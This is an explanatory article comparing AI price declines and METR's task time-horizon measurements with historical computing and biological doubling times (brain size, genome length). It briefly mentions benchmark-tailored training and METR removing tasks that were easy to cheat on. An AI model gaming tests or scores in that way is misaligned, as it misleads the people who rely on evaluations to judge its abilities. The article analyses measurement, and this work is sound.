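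The difference disappears when only the cost of arithmetic is compared. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% each year, almost exactly the rate at which computing improved from 1940 to 2001. A fair comparison of the cost of answers would need a long record of prices for the work ordinary software does, and Nordhaus's series does not include that work.

*The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms account for a threefold fall in price each year. The estimate uses only open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices near cost. It also excludes the effect of falling hardware prices. Multiplying it by the 1.49-fold yearly contribution from chips gives about 4.5, which leaves a factor of nearly three in the 13-fold yearly fall unexplained. Falling profit margins and training aimed at the benchmarks could each explain part of this remainder,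 which could well be smaller because the studies use different models and tests.

The computing series ends in 2001, as Tom's Hardware points out, but updating it would hardly change the result, since AI chips have lately improved at the old rate. A tougher test compares AI's three years with computing's fastest period instead of its 61-year average. The computing prices in Nordhaus's data halved every 11 months from 1985 to 1995, and AI's rate is still 3.4 times as fast.

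### How far to trust the 13-fold figure

Roodman and Bye describe a fall over five years, but the detailed data cover only three. For the period before 2023, back to the full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, they rely on what they call coarser evidence. At 13-fold a year, the fall is about 2,200-fold over three years and about 370,000-fold over five. The headline figures in the hundreds of thousands therefore depend heavily on the period with the weakest data.

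Three years is also a short period for judging a price trend. The pace of Nordhaus's series changed from decade to decade, and measuring only 1985 to 1988 would have given a badly wrong estimate of the long-run rate. The AI data do not rule out a similar change of pace, and Roodman and Bye leave open whether the trend will continue.

Training to the test could make the fall in price look steeper than it is. A developer can train a small model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark until it matches the score of a larger model that is better at everything else. The small model's low price is then counted as the price of a level of ability it does not really have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the study calls this "benchmark-maxxing" and argues that it cannot explain the result alone. The size of the fall supports that argument.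 At computing's long-run rate, prices would have fallen 3.4-fold over three years instead of 2,200-fold, so training to the test would have to account for a factor of more than 600 to explain the difference. It could still account for a factor of about ten, which would reduce the yearly rate from 13-fold to about sixfold.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies are losing investors' money. If they sell below cost, part of the fall in price comes from subsidies rather than better technology. But subsidies affect the rate only while they are growing. A company that went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them would make a one-time fourfold cut in its prices. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter after correcting for losses, but a fourfold correction would lower the yearly rate of price decline only from 13-fold to about eightfold.

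Profit margins may also explain why prices fall more slowly over time. The price of a newly reached score drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and engineering remove it. Hindustan Times adds that the slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks and that, if this explanation is right, the cost of producing the performance may not be falling as fast as its price.

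Whatever its cause, the slowdown means that 13-fold is an average over newer and older scores. A buyer who needs only what the best models could do two years ago should expect prices to fall about 4.7-fold a year. On a log scale, that is still 3.7 times computing's long-run rate and twice the rate of its best decade. If the best models stopped improving, no new scores would join the chart, the existing ones would age, and the average fall would drift towards the slower rate.

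A buyer also has to change models to get the lower price. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the study does not measure the average price of AI, and a business that built its product on o3 and never switched would have gained nothing from GPT-5.6 Luna. Switching takes work, because a new model can behave differently on tasks the benchmark does not cover. Many customers want the newest model rather than the cheapest one that matches an old score. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so a customer who always buys the best may see bills rise.

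Commentators disagree about what falling prices mean for the leading AI companies. Tom's Hardware expects them to make it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep customers or earn large profits, since any lead is short-lived. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that the leading companies are safer than they look because their models are becoming both more capable and cheaper to run at any given level of capability, which makes free open models less of a threat. The price study cannot settle this because it tracks the cheapest model at each score, regardless of who makes it.

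It also measures the price of answering a single exam question, which is cheap to mark. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, writing as Mira, pointed out that real work brings other costs, such as failed attempts, software to check the output and a person to approve it. Mira expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. For example, if an AI's answer costs $1 and a person's check costs $5, a 13-fold fall in the price of the answer cuts the total from $6 to about $5.08, a saving of 15%.

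## Measuring the growth of AI capability

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI capability in human working time, because a model's exam score gives little idea of whether it could finish a day's work. The doubling times that writers most often compare with Moore's Law, about seven months and about four months, come from this measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method. The researchers measured both very easy and very hard tasks by human working time, so they could compare OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with the models of 2025.

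### How METR measures a time horizon

The original set had 170 tasks. One, which takes a person three seconds, is to look at four file names and pick out the script. Tasks of about an hour include writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

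METR gets from these tasks to a doubling time in five steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 2025 paper it collected more than 800 attempts, or 2,529 hours of work. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.
2. The model attempts each task several times (about eight in 2025, six now), with tools for writing and running code. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is set at human performance.
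3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve, which can be written as

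p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the odds of success, or the expected number of successes per failure. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose four people finish a task in 20, 30, 30 and 45 minutes. METR would record it as a 30-minute task, because 30 is the fourth root of the product of their times, 810,000. Suppose also that there are five tasks at each of five lengths and that a model attempts each task six times, which makes 30 runs per length.

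| Human time | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1/2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1/4 |

The odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so β is 1 and the curve passes through every point. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter widely around the curve.

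Suppose this model came out eight months after one with a 15-minute horizon and 12 months before one with a four-hour horizon. A model with a 50-minute horizon released between this model and the four-hour one would not set a record, so METR would leave it out of the trend. The three record horizons are 0, 2 and 4 doublings above the first, at months 0, 8 and 20. The best-fitting straight line through them rises by 0.197 doublings a month, or one doubling every 5.1 months.

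### The doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in just over six years. Their fitted line gives one doubling every 207 days. The other estimates here come from METR's later extension of the series and its change of tasks in January 2026.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
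|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| Old tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| New tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | not given |
| Old tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| New tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |

The new set has 228 tasks. METR added 73, dropped 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53. These changes did not affect the estimate for the whole series, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest.

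The estimate since 2023 changed because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose. The horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The two models are 5.7 doublings apart on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new ones, and those two points alone would give doubling times of 172 and 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the trend it now measures is slightly different too.

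The doubling time is more certain than any single model's time horizon because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together and leaves the slope of the trend line unchanged.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

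Errors in the time estimates change the measured doubling time if they affect easy and hard tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected the cause was the benchmark's time estimates, which were too low for the easiest repairs. This made weak models look weaker than they were and the trend too steep. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error in the other direction. If METR's best people worked on the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

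METR limits the tokens a model may use but checks afterwards that the limit was high enough, so the cost of a run is not fixed. A model could therefore set a record partly by spending more on computation for each task. This makes the time horizon a different kind of measure from the price at fixed performance. The two trends cannot be multiplied to give a rate of overall progress, because some of the growth in horizons may come from spending that would appear as a cost in the price series.

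### The shortage of long tasks

A horizon is easiest to measure when a model succeeds on some long tasks and fails on others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could already do most of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

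METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is 16 months of progress, more than six times the two and a half months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast, made only a month earlier, that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Within weeks of that forecast, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The forecaster does not take the 12-hour figure literally but still sees it as a sign that the forecast was too low.

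METR has also revised its horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 more than once. The estimate was 4 hours and 50 minutes in early January, when AXRP published *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. Later that month it rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes on the new tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. By October the estimate was back to about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the figure from METR's data file. The first interval had extended to 21 hours.

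In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It added no other models before October, leaving out Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Claims about the horizons of models from the second half of 2026 are therefore mostly extrapolations. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, produced one widely shared estimate of 30 to 40 hours by converting Anthropic's internal capability score into a task length.

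Extending the method to longer tasks takes a lot of human time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a task that takes a month of work would use 668 hours, about a quarter of all the human time in the 2025 paper, and would measure the length of only that task.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the rest of the title, they write that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new evaluations include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

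Progress continued exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but models were weaker on work that called for judgment. Asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, test designs had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with the newest models. Such ratings can show improvement, but they have no units from which to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

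### What a 50% or 80% horizon means

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Up to 2025, the two grew at almost the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days. The choice of success rate still matters a great deal to anyone deciding which tasks to give a model. Claude Mythos Preview, whose results prompted the 16-hour notice, has an 80% horizon of four hours.

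One simple explanation for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is that a model has the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its success rate would then have a half-life, the idea in the title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). The measured gap is wider, and models succeed less often on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict. This suggests that some failures have little to do with task length.

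A model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% time horizon and fail consistently on others. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. Every run had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's statistical model predicts. Retrying after a failure therefore helps less than the success rate implies, and a user who learns which tasks a model can do will succeed more than half the time.

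Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, also tested the assumption behind METR's curve, which is that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They let the data determine the relationship and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for an AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

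Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding weakens the trend most around the time of GPT-4, when models were crossing the flat region, where a small gain in ability could look like a large gain in task length. Longer tasks could contain another such region, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

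### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the chart as evidence that general AI is near, while people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching disaster. Company executives have changed strategy because of it. But the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

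Kwa and colleagues measured two ways in which METR's tidy tasks differ from ordinary work. They rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though the trend over time was similar for tidy and messy tasks. They also timed people on some of METR's internal programming tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. The same model therefore has a much shorter time horizon when task length is based on the maintainers' times.

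In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the gap is far larger than this and is growing. He used records from Google and OpenAI of how often AI agents finish tasks for the companies' own staff. The agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

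Naam compared these figures with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on the index. The predicted horizon was therefore 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. METR had estimated that benchmark times could be up to ten times as long as expert times, but Naam concluded that this could not account for the difference.

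Naam's multiples make the size of the gap look more certain than it is. A horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but no one has measured a horizon of that length at 80% success. The longest in METR's published series is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. That comparison is also imperfect, because it sets an Anthropic model from the spring against OpenAI's agents in the autumn. The difference between contractors and staff could also explain more of the gap than Naam allows. If that difference were 18-fold, the top of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured, everything else would account for less than a factor of two.

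Naam's second claim, which matters more for doubling times, is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes the company's data quite differently. It reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

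Both descriptions can be true. A rough calculation places the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| Quantity | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon, from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
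| 80% horizon, from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are rough, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. The October figure does agree with Naam's 16 minutes, although his figure is adjusted and this one is not.

In March the 50% horizon was four times as long as the 80% horizon, the same ratio as in METR's benchmark results. By October the ratio was eight. OpenAI's agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Unclear requests, faulty tools and missing background knowledge could all cause this, since they can spoil a ten-minute job as easily as a four-hour one. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs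 but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure.

Seven months is a short period for a trend, and the tasks may have changed during it. Researchers will probably give agents harder and less well-defined work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the agents were improving quickly. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October.

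Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI is close. Hanania prefers to judge AI by market indicators. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, commenting on METR's November update, welcomed the move to test models on open-ended tasks and was not surprised that they do worse on these. OpenAI had also reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original set. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

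Naam accepts that exponential growth can close a large gap quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. But the time needed depends heavily on the success rate an employer requires. A workplace horizon that doubled every 131 days would grow 33-fold in under two years. If it doubled every 19 months, as the 80% horizon appears to have done at OpenAI, the same increase would take almost eight years.

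## Doubling times in biological evolution: brains and genomes

Unlike Harari, some writers give a doubling time for evolution, usually based on brain size or genome length. Their estimates range from under 2 million years to almost 400 million years, depending on what they measure and in which animals.

### The largest animal brain

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper on the long-run growth of the world economy, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the growth rate of the largest animal brain size for the time before humans. His data came from a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell and cover the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years, and relative brain size doubled roughly every 50 million.

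Relative brain size allows for the fact that bigger bodies have bigger brains. A common rule is

E = k · P^(2/3),

where E is brain mass, P is body mass and k is relative brain size. An animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain four times as heavy just to have the same k. Hanson's doubling time for the brain itself follows in four steps.

1. Taking logarithms gives ln E = ln k + (2/3) ln P, so the growth rate of the brain is that of k plus two thirds of that of the body.
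2. Relative brain size adds 1/50, or 0.0200 doublings per million years.
3. Body mass adds (2/3)/70, or 0.0095.
4. The total is 0.0295 doublings per million years, which is one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 in 550 million years.

The sum is correct only if one animal holds both records, but humans have the largest relative brains and blue whales the largest bodies. A 100-tonne blue whale has about 1,500 times the mass of a 65-kilogram person, so with a human k its brain would be some 130 times as heavy as ours, or about 180 kilograms. The heaviest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh about 8 kilograms, which is 4.5 doublings less. Subtracting these leaves fewer than 12 doublings in 550 million years, or one every 47 million years. The correction is rough because it assumes that the two records started out in the same animal.

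The two-thirds rule is part of the problem. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the relationship between brain and body mass in mammals is curved on a log chart. *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolutionary trend* (2024) reports that their data covered around 1,500 species and that the largest animals do not have proportionally bigger brains. A fixed exponent therefore overestimates how much brains grow with bodies in very large animals.

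Hanson's figure also describes a record series, which counts only the largest case at each date. Payne (2009), tracing the size of organisms through Earth's history, used the maximum because the mean or median size of all living things is much harder to determine. But the maximum can keep rising while most animals stay small, and it can also stop rising. Smith, Boyer, Brown and colleagues (2010) report in *The Evolution of Maximum Body Size of Terrestrial Mammals* that the largest land mammals grew almost exponentially after the dinosaurs died out, then levelled off on every continent about 40 million years ago.

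Hanson included the brain figure as a reference point and cautioned that it "isn't directly comparable" with his growth rates for human economies.

### Brains in the human lineage

For the ancestors of modern humans, fossils give a much shorter doubling time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into one set of 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years, measured by endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. Where studies disagreed about a fossil's size or age, Gingerich took the median. He left out infants, juveniles and a group of heavy-jawed relatives that form a separate branch.

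He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of volume against age. The line rises by 0.416 log units per million years, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.416, or 1.7 million years. Over the whole period, the fitted volume rises from about 375 cubic centimetres to 1,412, a 3.8-fold increase, which is slightly less than two doublings.

Grouping the fossils into 100,000-year intervals, about as precisely as researchers can date them, lowers the slope to 0.379 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.8 million years. Both lines average over two periods of growth and two in which brains hardly changed.

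Biologists often express such rates in haldanes, or standard deviations per generation. Gingerich assumed that one standard deviation of brain size is 10% and that a generation is 25 years. This gives a long-term rate of about 0.0001 haldanes, so average brain size took about 10,000 generations to increase by one standard deviation.

In *Life Before Earth*, a paper mainly about genomes, Sharov and Gordon (2013) give a doubling time of 3.2 million years for hominid brains, almost twice Gingerich's. They plotted brain size against the date when each species originated, using data from Wikipedia. They also calculated a doubling time of 3.0 million years for relative brain size "from chimps to humans". That calculation treats living chimpanzees as our ancestors, although chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as we have.

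Gingerich did not adjust for body size, which also increased. If body mass rose by half over the 3.2 million years, the two-thirds rule would explain a 1.3-fold increase in brain size, and relative brain size would have doubled about every 2.1 million years. The choice between these methods changes the doubling time by a factor of two at most, while using the record for all animals instead of the human lineage changes it by a factor of 20.

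### Brain size as a proxy for intelligence

How well brain size serves as a proxy for intelligence depends on which brains people compare.

Relative brain size is a better guide to intelligence across species than absolute size, because elephants and whales have much larger brains than people do. In *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization* (1985), the psychologist Harry Jerison argued that relative brain size has evolved in such an orderly way that, if the idea of intelligence didn't exist, someone would have to invent it to explain the pattern. He linked larger relative brains to unusual behaviours that require a lot of information processing. He also conceded that a century of research had produced no agreement on what animal intelligence is, which leaves little to test relative brain size against.

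Relative size also depends on the line used to predict brain mass from body mass. In a summary of their 2024 study, the researchers who found the curved relationship explain that a straight line has a built-in bias, because the slope is lower among large-bodied mammals. Some large species that seemed to have small brains for their size may seem that way only because they were compared with the wrong line. This matters for arguments about particular animals. For example, the anthropologist Dean Falk notes that people often cite relative brain size as evidence that whales and dolphins are extremely intelligent.

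Brain size is a more reliable proxy within the human lineage, where body sizes are similar. Over three million years, brains grew nearly fourfold and tools became far more sophisticated. But Sharov and Gordon point out that a brain's abilities may depend more on its structure, such as the density and connections of its neurons, than on its volume. Among living people, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so differences in volume account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

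Brain volume fails completely as a proxy for human ability in recent history. Gingerich's series shows a slight fall in brain size from the end of the last ice age to the present, a period in which people invented farming, writing and science.

Sharov and Gordon's explanation is that people began to store knowledge outside their own heads. To estimate how fast this stored knowledge grew, they used the number of Chinese characters, which rose from about 2,500 some 3,200 years ago to about 47,000 today. They reported a doubling time of 825 years, though those two counts alone give about 760. Dictionaries keep characters that hardly anyone uses, so the count is probably a poor measure of what people can do. A blog at the University of Waikato dismissed the paper's move from genes to culture and technology as "apples & oranges".

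### Genome length

Sharov and Gordon's main figure, a doubling every 376 million years, is the slowest of the well-known estimates. MIT Technology Review's *Moore's Law and the Origin of Life* (2013) compared it with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The figure is based on five data points from Sharov's earlier paper, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006).

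| Group | Appeared, billion years ago | Living species measured | Genome, million base pairs | Share counted as functional | Functional length, million base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 | Two microbes with very small genomes | 0.5 | All | 0.5 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 to 2.3 | A single-celled parasite | 2.9 | All | 2.9 |
| Worms | 1.0 | *C. elegans* | 97 | 75% | 73 |
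| Fish | 0.5 | Fugu, a pufferfish | 400 | One third | 133 |
| Mammals | 0.125 | Mouse, rat and human | 3,200 | 15% | 480 |

A base pair is one letter of DNA. Sharov counted only DNA that has a function and does not repeat other DNA, because total genome length is a poor measure of complexity. Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans. The South American lungfish's genome is about 30 times as long as ours, and the genome of the Japanese flower *Paris japonica* is about 50 times as long. Biologists call this mismatch between genome length and complexity the C-value paradox. Most of the extra length consists of repeated sequences or, in many plants, additional copies of the whole genome.

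Critics can still object to the choice of groups. Sharov left plants out, partly because it is hard to tell how much of their DNA is redundant and partly because their functional genomes grew more slowly, and he wanted to follow the groups that grew fastest. Thale cress has about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal, although flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time by his dates. His line is therefore another series of records and does not measure the pace of evolution in general. A commenter on the Waikato post asked which worms he meant, and noted that yeast, a simple eukaryote, has about 12 million base pairs, four times Sharov's figure for eukaryotes.

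A deeper problem is that every genome in the table belongs to a species alive today. Sharov had no DNA from a fish that lived 500 million years ago, so he used a modern pufferfish, which has an unusually compact genome. For the two oldest groups he chose the smallest genomes he could find, all from parasites or similarly dependent microbes that may have lost genes. He acknowledged the possible gene loss and said that small starting genomes gave the most cautious estimate of life's age, since they make the line steeper. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought modern microbes were no guide to early ones, because billions of years of selection had made them so efficient.

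The doubling time changes fairly little when some of these doubts are taken into account. Sharov's line rises 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling every 338 million years. When he shifted the two oldest points within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold, or a doubling every 450 to 250 million years. The share of mammalian DNA counted as functional also has a fairly small effect. Estimates run from the 5% conserved across mammal species to the 80% suggested by ENCODE, a large project that catalogues what DNA does. Refitting the five points with those extremes gives doubling times of 370 and 290 million years.

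Sharov and Gordon's doubling time of 376 million years does not follow from the 2006 slope or fit their own date for the origin of life. On that line, today's largest functional genomes are about 29 doublings from a single base pair. At 338 million years each, those doublings take 9.7 billion years, which matches the date they report, but at 376 million years each they would take 10.8 billion.

### Running the line back to the origin of life

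Sharov and Gordon became well known for their estimate of when life began. They extended the trend line for the logarithm of genome size back to zero, where the genome is one base pair long, and got a date of 9.7 billion years ago, plus or minus 2.5 billion. Because Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, they concluded that life began elsewhere and reached Earth as bacterial spores, an idea called panspermia.

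Reviewers had criticized the argument in 2006, and their reports appear with Sharov's paper. Eugene Koonin, who studies the evolution of genomes, objected that it combines prokaryotes and eukaryotes even though their histories differ. All life was prokaryotic for up to two billion years, yet the chart has only one point for prokaryotes, and he knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time or since. He thought complexity had risen explosively at first and then stalled until eukaryotes appeared.

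Sharov replied that prokaryotic genomes grew more slowly than eukaryotic ones, doubling about every 760 million years in bacteria, so treating prokaryotes separately would push the origin of life even further back. But he got that rate by drawing a line from the smallest genome 3.5 billion years ago to the largest bacterial genome known today. This method assumes gradual growth, which Koonin disputed.

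Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had borrowed, was harsher and called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times also fell on a straight line, but that he would not use it to predict when he would break the world record. He also thought life could not have started with a few nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. If the first organism had a genome of some minimum size, the line should stop at that size, which is unknown.

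Sharov and Gordon defended the constant rate by arguing that although species appear and die out in bursts, these bursts mostly rearrange existing genes, while new functions accumulate steadily. They expected early life to have evolved more slowly than later life, if anything, because it lacked accurate copying machinery. They proposed that life began as simple self-sustaining molecules on the surface of oil droplets, which could pass on useful traits before DNA existed. They also cited reports of bacterial spores that revived after 25 to 35 million years, which they considered long enough for a journey between stars. In 2006 Sharov had claimed only that the data were consistent with exponential growth, and that they did not prove it.

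If life started on Earth, early genomes had to grow from one base pair to half a million, which takes 19 doublings. If this took a billion years, from 4.5 to 3.5 billion years ago, genomes doubled every 53 million years, about six times as fast as Sharov's line. If it took only 300 million years, they doubled about 21 times as fast. That is a large change, but brains in the human lineage grew 20 times as fast as the record for all animals, so a change on this scale is possible.

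*Earth before life* (Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever, 2014) corrects for random errors in the dates. These errors make the fitted line too flat, so when it is extended back in time it reaches one base pair too early. Assuming a typical dating error of 500 million years, the correction steepens the slope by 14% and moves the origin of life to about 8.5 billion years ago. The 95% interval around the new line just reaches the age of Earth. This is a weak rebuttal, because it shows only that five points cannot exclude an origin on Earth. For the line itself to start 4.5 billion years ago, the dating errors would have to be about 1.8 billion years.

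Newer evidence about early microbes is more damaging to Sharov's trend. Why Evolution Is True's *New paper puts the last universal common ancestor* (2024) describes work by Moody and colleagues, who estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of about 2.5 million base pairs, as long as those of many modern bacteria. Replacing Sharov's oldest point with this one and refitting the line gives a doubling time of about 540 million years and puts the origin of life 15 billion years ago. That is before the Big Bang, so genomes cannot have grown at a constant rate since life began.

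IEET's *Moore's law and the origin of life* raises a more basic objection, that Moore's Law is a generalisation from one very specific set of data. Its success with chips gives no reason to expect genomes to follow a similar line outside the period covered by the data. The doubling time of 376 million years is a passable summary of how the largest functional genomes grew from early microbes to mammals, if readers accept living species as stand-ins for ancient ones. The date for the origin of life does not strengthen that estimate.

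### How many times slower than AI

People quote ratios of these doubling times to those for AI. The table divides each biological doubling time by METR's 196.5 days for the time horizon since 2019, Epoch AI's 5.2 months for training compute, and Moore's two years.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Slower than AI time horizon | Slower than training compute | Slower than Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
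| Brain volume, human lineage | 1.7 million years | 3 million times | 4 million times | 0.8 million times |
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 60 million times | 80 million times | 17 million times |
| Functional genome length | 376 million years | 700 million times | 870 million times | 190 million times |

The ratios of biological doubling times to the time horizon's doubling time differ by a factor of more than 200, and nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of biological quantity. Switching to METR's faster trend since 2023 would raise every figure in that column by only half. Accurately quoted figures can therefore make evolution look 3 million or 700 million times slower than AI progress.

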